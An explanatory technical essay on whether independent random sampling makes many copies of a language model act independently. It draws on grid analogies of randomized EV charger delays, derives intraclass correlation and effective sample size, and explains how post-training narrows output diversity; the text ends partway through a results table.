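# Whether sampling randomness makes language model instances behave independently

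## Device fleets, language models and where the randomness comes from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, usually by choosing each piece at random from several candidates. One model can run in millions of conversations at once, and some of those runs now act on people's behalf by answering customers, screening applications, buying things or writing software. If every run made the same choice in the same situation, one mistake or odd preference would be repeated in every run that faced that situation. But each run draws its own random numbers, so a large population of runs might spread over many different actions without anyone arranging it. How far they spread depends on what the randomness acts on and how much it can change the choice.

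A *model* is one particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A *copy*, or instance, is one running conversation or agent that uses those weights. Copies of a model share every weight but draw separate random numbers. A *vendor* is a company that trains models and offers them to users, often several models at a time. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues a text in the way similar texts continue. Further training, by imitation of examples and by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), turns it into a *post-trained* model, the assistant or agent that most people use. A product name can refer to different models over time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a provider can put a new version behind an unchanged name, in which case every copy behind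 that name changes together.

### Why identical devices switch together

Electrical engineers already deal with large populations of identical decision-makers. A smart charger, a thermostat or a home battery follows a fixed rule to switch on, switch off or change power in response to an input, such as the current electricity price or a dispatch signal from a grid operator. Two devices with the same rule and input take the same action at the same moment.

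Devices that respond to no common signal mostly avoid this, because their owners keep different hours. Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues (2026), in *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices*, analyzed the charging records of 139 Swedish electric cars. Each car's own peak averaged 7.1 kW, but the combined load peaked at only 1.17 kW per car. The researchers then replaced these habits with a rule that each house with an electric car minimizes its yearly electricity bill given the spot price, which is the wholesale price shared by a whole region. They simulated the effect on local grids serving 5.1 million customers. With every privately owned car electric, the rule overloaded the transformers of 42% of customers, compared with 0.5% under the recorded habits. Part of that gap comes from a higher charging power in the optimized case, and the model assumes perfect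 foresight, so the 42% figure is more a measure of the incentive than a forecast. Adding a tariff on each household's monthly peak reduced the share to 6.9%, with each household drawing less power but still charging at the same time as the others.

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of price-responsive charging, and almost all of them found a new peak in local load. One study simulated 1,000 cars on a feeder in South Australia. When timers started all the cars charging at the beginning of the off-peak rate, their load peaked at 3,688 kW, compared with 871 kW under a flat rate with drivers charging on arrival.

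Hirth thinks that most of this literature overstates the problem, because 34 of the 38 simulation studies in the review treat the price as given. In practice, a national fleet that crowds into the cheapest hour would raise the price of that hour. Hirth simulated 100 households on one German grid, half of which had an electric car that charged according to price. When prices did not react to the cars, the grid's peak rose by 260%, adjusted for the extra electricity that cars use. When prices did react, it rose by 5%. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) makes the corresponding argument about home batteries. This feedback limits the peak only if electricity retailers anticipate how their customers will respond. The peaks also return where electric cars cluster in one neighbourhood, because demand from a few streets cannot change a national price.

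In Hirth's simulation, the charging rule includes no random draw, and the cars spread out because the price signal changes as they respond to it. But when ten thousand copies of a language model receive the same question, an answer does not become less attractive as more copies give it, unless somebody builds in a penalty.

### Randomness added on purpose

When the signal does not make devices act at different times, engineers can add random delays. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) explains that if charge points all switched at once, for instance when power returns after an outage, the sudden change in demand could destabilize the grid. Regulation 11 of Great Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* therefore requires a charge point to wait for a new random time of up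 to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, whenever current would start to flow or its rate would change. The charge point must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, with a maximum that an operator can raise or lower remotely. The delay does not apply when the owner or user overrides it, when an equivalent random delay has already taken effect, or when the charge point is providing a response service to the grid. According to the UK government's *Regulations* guidance for sellers, the rules cover private charge points sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022.

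If 10,000 chargers of 7 kW each react to the same price drop at midnight without a delay, demand jumps by 70 MW at once. With starts spread evenly over 600 seconds, about 17 chargers start each second, and demand climbs by roughly 117 kW per second, or 7 MW per minute. At the 1,800-second setting, the climb slows to about 39 kW per second. The even spread is an assumption, because the regulation does not name a probability distribution. Under that assumption, the number of starts in any one second at the 600-second setting usually falls between about 13 and 21. After ten minutes at that setting, all 10,000 chargers are running and the load is 70 MW, the same as without the delay. Because the rule slows the rise without changing the final level, it helps operators who must match generation to demand from moment to moment, but does little for an undersized transformer on a street where cars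 charge for hours.

A second method puts chance into the switching rule. For example, each water heater receives a common signal, then turns on or off with a probability that depends on the signal and its own water temperature. The signal sets the fraction of heaters that respond, and chance determines which ones. *Functional role of synchronization* (Mehta and Meyn, 2025), a survey of the control of large populations of oscillating systems, treats a water heater as an oscillator that cycles between heating and cooling. According to the survey, the worst outcome of a badly designed scheme is that the heaters synchronize and cause massive surges in power consumption.

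Their survey also describes a case where private randomness does not guarantee independence. In the Kuramoto model, a standard description of coupled oscillators, each oscillator has its own natural frequency and its own independent random disturbance, and is pulled towards the phases of the others. Below a critical strength of pull, the oscillators run almost independently. Above it, they settle into a common rhythm despite their separate disturbances. Copies of a language model in separate conversations do not influence one another in this way, but agents that read each other's output may.

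The charger's random delay protects the grid because of how engineers and regulators set it up, and the protection depends on software applying the delay every time. In the consultation on the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), officials reported that some in the industry had read the user's override as permission to disable the delay permanently. They proposed to limit an override to a single event, and to extend the delay to electric heating appliances and home batteries. The delay also randomises the start time, which is the quantity that threatens the grid; randomising the colour of the charger's display would not help. The regulation sets the width of the spread in advance instead of leaving it to each charger.

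### How a language model draws its words

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model uses its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Only the draw involves chance. As Joshi and colleagues put it, the model implements a fixed function from an input text to a probability distribution, and in principle the same text always yields the same distribution.

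Their example is a recipe that calls for sugar, flour, and a third ingredient not yet written. Suppose the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500, "butter" 0.499, and everything else 0.001. Of 10,000 copies that continue this text, about 5,000 will write "eggs" and about 4,990 "butter". The chosen word becomes part of the text and affects all later probabilities, so two copies that choose different words can go on to write quite different recipes.

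*Temperature*, written T, controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidate tokens. The software divides every score by T before it computes the probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. Three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1 have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one. In practice, "temperature zero" means that the software skips the draw and always picks the top token (*greedy decoding*). Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. For example, *top-p* or nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p.

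A starting value, called the seed, determines the random numbers that the generator produces. Separate copies normally have separate seeds. If an operator gave every copy the same seed and prompt, this would remove most of the variety that sampling provides, just as a fleet of chargers would start together if they all drew the same delay.

### Differences that remain at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, yet copies with the same input often write different text. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. In the recipe example, a change of 0.001 in each number is enough to move "eggs" from 0.500 to 0.499 and "butter" from 0.499 to 0.500, and greedy decoding then writes "butter" instead of "eggs".

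This variation usually comes from other users' traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the finding of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that nearly all such services give inconsistent output mainly because load, and with it batch size, varies. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test, at temperature zero, varied by double-digit percentages between runs, although final answers were often much more consistent than the wording around them. Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that fixes the order of the additions, but the system then runs more slowly.

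Numerical noise of this kind would be a poor substitute for a randomized delay because, at temperature zero, it changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied, and a software update can remove it. Any claim that copies spread out by themselves must therefore depend on sampling, which is the deliberate source of randomness.

### The hypothesis

Language models do not follow fixed rules as chargers do, but that does not by itself make their copies behave independently. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes a similar distinction between deterministic software agents, such as a heating controller, and probabilistic ones, whose actions nobody can predict in advance because of their many internal parameters and outside influences. An agent can be unpredictable in this sense and still do what its copies do, since ten thousand copies could all give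 the same surprising answer.

Software carries out sampling at every token, just as it carries out the charger's delay, but the resemblance is otherwise weaker. Sampling selects tokens, whereas the people who depend on a model care about its decisions, and two copies can word a recommendation differently while recommending the same purchase. The spread of the probabilities is also a by-product of training. No rule guarantees a minimum spread, and post-training tends to concentrate the probabilities on a few answers, an effect called mode collapse. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.98, about 9,800 of 10,000 copies will give that answer even when each samples separately.

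The hypothesis to test is that separate random draws make copies of a model act independently enough that a large population of them does not act in unison. It fails if copies in the same situation mostly make the same choice regardless of their random draws.

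## What independent sampling does and does not guarantee

Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each receive the same refund request, word for word, and each must approve or refuse it. The weights and the prompt determine the probability θ (theta) that a copy approves. Each copy makes its own random draws, so someone who already knows θ learns nothing about one copy's decision from another's. This is called *conditional independence* because the decisions are independent given a fixed model and prompt.

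The people who depend on the copies rarely know θ. If they see one copy approve a doubtful request, they have reason to expect that others will approve it too, because the approval is evidence that θ is high for this request. Because all the copies share the same θ, their decisions are correlated for an observer who does not know it, even though no copy has influenced another.

Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of dependence in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*. They took eight classifiers, each a language model with particular instructions and settings, and asked each one 100 times about each of 20 prompts from a safety dataset. Within a single prompt, the correlation between two classifiers' answers lay between −0.10 and 0.15, which is roughly the scatter expected from 100 independent draws. When the researchers pooled all the prompts, the correlation between some pairs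 reached 0.69, because the same prompts were clear or difficult for both classifiers. The study used different classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to copies of one model, which have even more in common because they share θ exactly.

### How a shared probability produces correlation

The correlation between copies follows from how much θ varies from one situation to the next. Let s be the average of θ over all the situations the copies face, for instance all the refund requests in a year. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the result for repeated attempts at a problem, and the same steps apply to any yes-or-no action:

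1. Before anyone knows the situation, a single copy acts with probability s. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that probability is s(1−s).
2. In a situation with probability θ, two copies both act with probability θ², because their draws are separate. Averaged over situations, this is the mean of θ².
3. If the copies were independent overall, they would both act with probability s². The excess, the mean of θ² minus s², is the covariance of the two copies. It is also the definition of the variance of θ.
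4. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single copy gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / [s(1−s)]

This ρ is the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0 if θ is the same in every situation, and 1 if θ is always either 0 or 1, so that in each situation all the copies act or none do. It is also the fraction of a single copy's unpredictability that comes from the situation rather than from the copy's own draws.

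The number of copies that act is a sum of N yes-or-no outcomes. Its variance contains N individual variances, each s(1−s), and N(N−1) covariances between ordered pairs of copies, each ρs(1−s). Adding them gives:

Var(total) = N s(1−s) [1 + (N−1)ρ]

Without correlation, the bracket equals 1. Survey statisticians call the bracket the *design effect* and have used it for decades, because people in one household resemble one another and ten interviews in one home are worth fewer than ten interviews in ten homes. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective number*, the number of fully independent copies that would pin down the average rate of action equally well:

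effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

As N grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. A group reaches half that limit with about 1/ρ copies, so nearly all the copies in a large group add almost nothing.

| Copies | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 | 1.2 |
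| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two copies, but in a population of 10,000 it makes the variance of the total about 100 times what it would be if the copies were independent.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by giving 350 prompts to eight model variants under three sets of guardrails. Its statistical tests treated every response as independent, but the correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 responses had the precision of about 1,716 independent ones, and the published error margins were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The main findings held after correction. The effective sample size was that large only because there were 350 different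 prompts, since responses to a single prompt, however many, could not have had the precision of more than about six independent ones.

### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a population of 10,000 copies faces two kinds of situation equally often, with θ = 0.95 in one and θ = 0.05 in the other. The average s is 0.5. θ is always 0.45 away from that average, so its variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. Dividing by s(1−s) = 0.25 gives ρ = 0.81.

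About 9,500 copies act in a situation of the first kind, and about 500 in the second. The copies' separate random draws move these totals by about 22 either way (one standard deviation, the square root of 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05). The effective number of independent copies is 10,000 divided by 8,100, or about 1.2.

In a second population, θ is 0.5 in every situation, so the total is about 5,000, give or take 50. This population, unlike the first, resembles a fleet of chargers with a randomized delay, because the spread is the same every time the devices respond.

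An observer who watched only one copy could not tell the two populations apart, because a single copy acts half the time in both. The observer would have to compare copies in the same situation, where two copies do the same thing 90.5% of the time in the first population and 50% of the time in the second. Running each prompt once can therefore show how often a model acts, but not whether its copies would act together.

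Adding copies does not help. Dividing the variance of the total by N² gives the variance of the share of copies that act, which splits into two parts:

Var(share) = Var(θ) + [average of θ(1−θ)] / N

The second part comes from private draws and shrinks towards zero as N grows. The first part does not depend on N, so the sum cannot fall below it. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) reaches the same formula by a slightly different route and concludes that as samples from one prompt accumulate, their average settles on the rate for that prompt, not on the model's average rate over all prompts. In the first population above, a million copies would give totals of 950,000 or 50,000, each within about 220. As a share of the population, the private noise is a tenth of what it was with 10,000 copies, while the swing between situations is as large as before. The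 population's behaviour in a given situation therefore becomes more predictable as the population grows.

Sampling therefore protects a system that has to absorb the total if θ stays near a tolerable level in every situation, but not if θ jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 when the news or the wording of a prompt changes.

### What de Finetti's theorem adds

The derivation began by assuming a shared probability θ. Bruno de Finetti's theorem instead requires only that the copies are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels changes no probabilities, and that one could add more such copies without limit. Their yes-or-no outcomes must then behave as if someone had picked a hidden probability once, at random, and flipped a separate coin with that bias for each copy.

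This result is useful because it applies even if nobody knows how the model makes its decisions. Anything that makes interchangeable copies act alike, such as training data, a shared prompt or a shared news feed, has the same effect on these outcomes as variation in a hidden θ. It also follows that ρ cannot be negative, because a variance cannot be negative.

Ideally, an engineer would want the copies' actions to be negatively correlated, because that makes the total steadier. A central scheduler that picks exactly 5,000 of the 10,000 copies at random and tells only those to act would produce a total of 5,000 every time. Each copy would still act with probability one half, but the correlation between any two would be slightly negative (−1/9,999), because selecting one copy leaves fewer places for the rest. At θ = 0.5, copies that draw separately produce a total of 5,000 give or take 50 at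 best, and a steadier total requires coordination or feedback.

### Dependence, difficulty and concentration

Writers on repeated sampling use "correlation" and "independence" for several different things, and much apparent disagreement disappears once these are apart.

*Dependence between runs on one prompt* asks whether copies are linked even after one fixes the prompt. Separate random draws should make it zero.

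*Spread between prompts* is how much θ varies from one prompt to another. It produces the correlation in the 10,000-copy example, and it exists even if every draw is independent.

*Concentration of answers* is how much of the probability on a single prompt falls on the most common answers. The usual measure is the *effective number of answers*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Ten equally likely answers give an effective number of 10. If one answer has probability 0.98, the effective number is about 1.04, regardless of how the remaining 0.02 is divided.

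Bay and Yearick analyzed a public set of samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Each of five separate sessions contains 256 attempts at every problem, sampled at temperature 0.8. If something linked the attempts within a session, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. After subtracting the chance variation, Bay and Yearick estimated the dependence between runs at 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. The correlation between two attempts at the same problem, pooled over all 500 problems, was 0.401, almost all of it because some problems were easier than others. On the median problem, the 256 answers were as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over about 13 different answers.

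The value of 0.0007 is close to zero but not quite negligible for very large populations. If it carried over to 10,000 copies with θ fixed at 0.5, the standard deviation would grow from 50 to about 140, which is still far smaller than a swing of 9,000 between situations. In this experiment, then, sampling was nearly independent, and the remaining correlation came from the problems.

Bay and Yearick describe the answers as sharply concentrated, which is fair compared with 256 different answers. But 13 effective answers is a lot if the question is whether copies act in unison, because the most common answer can then make up at most 28% of the samples. A weak model working on hard problems spreads its samples, mostly across different wrong answers.

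A stronger model on easier problems can produce a very different pattern of answers at almost the same ρ. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, 30 times per problem at temperature 1. They used the first ten samples to identify the leading answer to each problem and scored the other 20 by whether they matched it. ρ was 0.435 on 300 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test and 0.480 on 150 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. But on GSM8K the samples were unanimous on 283 of the 300 problems, and an average of about 98% of the later samples matched the leading answer, compared with about 42% on AIME.

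The two values of ρ are close because ρ measures the share of variation that lies between problems, and on GSM8K that share was large even though there was very little variation in total. Copies with a ρ of 0.4 can nearly always agree or mostly disagree. The chance that two copies in the same situation take different actions is 2(1−ρ)s(1−s), which depends on the average rate s as well as on ρ. For example, if a model gives one action a probability of 0.98 in every situation, ρ is 0 and 10,000 copies have an effective number of 10,000. These copies are independent by the statistical definition, although nearly all of them take the same action every time.

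ρ depends on the set of prompts as well as the model. When Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sorted the AIME problems into five groups by how strongly the first ten samples agreed, ρ fell from 0.48 overall to between 0.04 and 0.14 within each group. Most of the overall value had come from mixing easy and hard problems. Predicting how a population of copies will behave in deployment therefore requires knowing ρ for the situations that arise there.

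The terminology can be confusing even within one paper. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) state that independent sampling has ρ = 0 by construction. They also report a value of 0.51 for copies that have not yet communicated, on a scale where 1 means that every copy gives the same answer. These can both be true because the zero refers to dependence between runs on one prompt, while the 0.51 measures how often separate runs give the same answer.

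### Why a model with independent samples repeats its mistakes

Users of language models often notice that they get the same wrong answer when they ask again, which seems inconsistent with independent sampling. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that has the same meaning in all 15 random samples, taken at temperature 0.5, and in the greedy decoding output.

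Independent samples can all repeat the same error. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the chance that 15 independent draws all return it is 0.99^15, or about 86%. At a probability of 0.9 the chance is 21%, and at 0.5 it is about 3 in 100,000. A repeated mistake is therefore evidence about the probabilities the model gives to answers to that question, not evidence that the draws were dependent.

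The distinction matters when copies vote to cancel out errors. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the standard bound for independent voters: if each is right with probability p above one half, the majority of n voters is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p−½)²). With p = 0.6 and 1,001 voters, that is at most about 2 in a billion. The bound requires p to be 0.6 on every question. Suppose copies are right with probability 0.9 on 62.5% of questions and 0.1 on the other 37.5%. The average is still 0.6, but a large vote is now wrong on 37.5% of questions, against 40% for a single copy. Aksu proves more generally that if shared causes of error can push the voters' accuracy below one half, some error remains no matter how many voters are added.

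Bay and Yearick's data show the same effect. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and that figure barely changed after about 64 attempts. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness of individual draws, but it doesn't correct errors in the probabilities the model learned in training.

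### Randomness in wording and randomness in action

So far θ has been the probability of an action, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. The two are connected by a sum. The probability of an action is the total probability of all the texts that lead to it:

P(action) = sum of P(text) over every text that results in the action

A lot of randomness can disappear in this sum. Suppose a model answers the refund request with a short paragraph, choosing evenly between two equivalent phrasings in ten places. There are 1,024 possible paragraphs, and two copies write the same one only about once in a thousand times. If all 1,024 paragraphs approve the refund, then θ = 1 and every copy takes the same action, even though their texts almost always differ.

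Word choice affects the action only where the probability of acting depends on the preceding words. Suppose half the copies begin by discussing the customer's history and the other half by quoting the refund policy. If copies approve with probability 0.9 after the first opening and 0.2 after the second, then θ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and about 5,500 of the 10,000 approve. In this case, an early random choice of words spreads the copies across both decisions. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the temperature setting or the variety of the prose.

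Claude Haiku 4.5's GSM8K results show that answers can vary little even when the wording is free to vary. The model was prompted for brief reasoning followed by a final number. With sampling at temperature 1, the final numbers agreed on 283 of 300 problems.

Outputs can also be compared at levels between exact wording and final outcome, and how independent the copies appear can change with the level. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on arithmetic word problems with large numbers. When copies did not see each other's answers to the same problem, the variety of numerical answers kept growing with group size, reaching the equivalent of about six distinct answers at 30 copies. Variety in whether the answers were right or wrong soon stopped growing. Copies that got a problem wrong gave different wrong numbers, so their answers varied even though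 they all failed. For a population of agents, the relevant level is the one at which their combined actions affect other people, such as the number of refunds granted, shares sold or applicants rejected.

### When copies share more than the prompt

Conditional independence assumes that copies share no randomness once the prompt and the weights are fixed, and some systems violate this assumption. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe point to methods that sample the beginning of a chain of reasoning once and branch many continuations from it, and to software that reuses random numbers across samples. In the refund example, suppose a coordinating program samples the opening once and gives it to all 10,000 copies. Either about 9,000 or about 2,000 copies then approve, depending on that single draw. Each copy still has a 0.55 probability of approving before the opening is known, but the correlation between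 copies on this same prompt rises from 0 to 0.49. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did not measure this kind of dependence on real systems, so 0.49 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of its size in practice.

Ordinary infrastructure can have a similar effect. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats independence between responses as an assumption that needs justification, and lists shared users, incidents, retrieval snapshots, caches and serving routes among the things that can undermine it. A cache that stores one response and returns it to later users replaces many draws with one. A retrieval snapshot, the stored set of documents a system searches, puts the same text into many prompts, so an error in one document shifts θ for every copy whose prompt includes it.

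Copies can also read one another's output. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let copies see the others' answers and revise their own, the agreement score on the arithmetic problems rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Each copy still used its own random numbers, but after the first round its prompt included other copies' randomly sampled answers, so chance variation in a few early answers could spread to the rest of the group.

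## How post-training narrows the distribution being sampled

Training sets the probabilities that copies of a model sample from, so it limits how much random sampling can make their outputs differ. A base model spreads its probability over many continuations, including careless and mistaken ones. Post-training shifts that probability towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Researchers broadly agree that the resulting assistant is usually more useful and less varied, but they disagree about which part of the training causes most of the narrowing.

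### What reward training aims for

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a scoring rule gives each answer y a reward r(y). The rule may be a second model trained on human preferences or a program that checks whether the answer is correct. If reward were the only goal, the model would do best by always producing the single highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that nobody would want this even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

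Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a number β sets its strength. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best π follows in four steps:

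1. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers drawn from π. The whole objective is therefore the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].
2. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the expression inside the average equals −β log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. Rescale the denominator so that it sums to one over all answers, and call the result π*. Rescaling only adds a constant, so the objective is a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*).
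4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π*, which gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers a and b, the odds under π* are the odds under the reference model multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Suppose two answers start at 50% each, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9:

| β | Share of the better answer | Share of the other answer | Copies out of 10,000 giving the other answer |
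|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | about 2,690 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | about 1,190 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 67 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 0 |

The second answer is nearly as good as the first in every row, and only the penalty changes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this formula that optimizing the objective correctly naturally reduces diversity. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and at a β of 0.001 the target puts almost all its probability on one answer.

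Under this penalty, answers that earn equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Programs that check mathematics or code often give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.45, another correct solution 0.05, and wrong answers the remaining 0.50. As the penalty weight β shrinks, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 0 and the probabilities of the two solutions approach 0.90 and 0.10, which is still a ratio of nine to one. Weakening the penalty further does not change this ratio, because both solutions earn the same reward.

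*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It reasons that π* gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. This is correct, but that probability can be too small to matter. In the last row of the table, the second answer has a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so no realistic population of copies would ever produce it.

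### The target or the route to it

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence that these methods minimize. KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward version is large when the model misses answers that the target covers, so minimizing it pushes the model to spread its probability over more answers. The reverse version is large when the model gives answers that the target makes unlikely, so a model can keep it low by concentrating on one of the target's peaks and ignoring the others. Step 3 of the derivation contains the reverse version.

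The two explanations apply in different circumstances. Both divergences are zero only when the model matches the target exactly, so if the target is 99.3% to 0.7%, a model flexible enough to match it will end up there whichever divergence training minimizes. The direction of the divergence matters when the model cannot match the target or when training stops early. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyzed a penalty that uses the forward divergence. This penalty changes the target as well as how training approaches it, and under common settings the new target also tends to concentrate on one high-reward region.

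Minimizing the reverse KL divergence does not always make a model lose more of what it knew than minimizing the forward KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised training as minimizing the forward version and reinforcement learning as minimizing the reverse. The forward version favours coverage, but stretching a model to cover new data can pull probability away from its old abilities. Reinforcement learning can move one group of answers towards higher reward and leave the rest alone.

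The route matters more when there is no penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training that maximizes average reward and nothing else. Let p be an answer's current probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. In their idealized model of training, the odds between answers i and j change according to

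rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

The model samples a popular answer more often, so training reinforces it more, even when a rarer answer is equally good. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and a wrong one starts at 0.50. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer falls to 0.01, the correct ones end at about 0.82 and 0.17. The split between them goes from 60:40 to roughly 83:17, although their rewards are equal. The KL-regularized target would have kept it at 60:40.

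Sinha and colleagues' proof of this collapse applies in full only to training without a KL penalty, which pulls the probabilities back towards the reference model. They therefore go too far in presenting the collapse as independent of regularization. Their experiments do show the tendency in a small artificial world with four equally good regions, where a standard algorithm concentrated most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for randomness.

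Training language models on checkable problems produces a related pattern. A single attempt succeeds more often, but the chance of at least one success in several attempts frequently falls, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe as a central paradox of this training. Additional attempts help only if they differ from the ones that failed.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Post-training can make an answer less likely because it scored lower or because it was rarer to begin with. Human ratings can also make rarer answers score lower. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse partly to *typicality bias*, the tendency of people who compare answers to prefer the more typical text.

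A simple way to write this bias is to let the reward be the answer's quality plus α · log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the preference for text that the reference model already finds likely. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

The probabilities of two equally good answers now move further apart. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, and probabilities of 60% and 40% become 77% and 23%. With β = 0.02, the exponent is 6, and they become 92% and 8%. An exponent of 3 has the same effect on whole answers as sampling at a temperature of one third. The value of α is illustrative, and the size of the effect in a real model depends on how strong the bias in its rating data is.

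Disagreement between raters can disappear in a similar way. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, and it sets the gap between their rewards to the log of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the language model started out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 1 would make it give A 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.05 it would give A about 98% of the time, so copies of it would agree with each other far more than the raters did. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that standard methods can amplify a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference for the majority's view.

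### Narrow demonstrations

Before any reward training, most assistants go through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. If the data contain one answer per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of one. Models also apply what they learn to prompts outside the training data, so similar examples can narrow their answers to those prompts too. Developers now often generate the examples with other language models, and examples from one or two of these "teachers" can be very alike.

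Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage of post-training. They compared 13 models with seven billion parameters each, all descended from the same base model. Two of the three lines go through SFT, then *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards:

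- Think, the reasoning line, begins with about 2.3 million worked examples from two teacher models.
- Instruct starts from the Think model as it stood after SFT, then goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks cover summarization, code, mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, instruction following, story writing and conversations that touch on contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. Software converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The semantic diversity for a prompt is the average distance between its answers' vectors. For the reasoning models, the researchers compared only the final answers.

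| Line | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | single stage | 93% |

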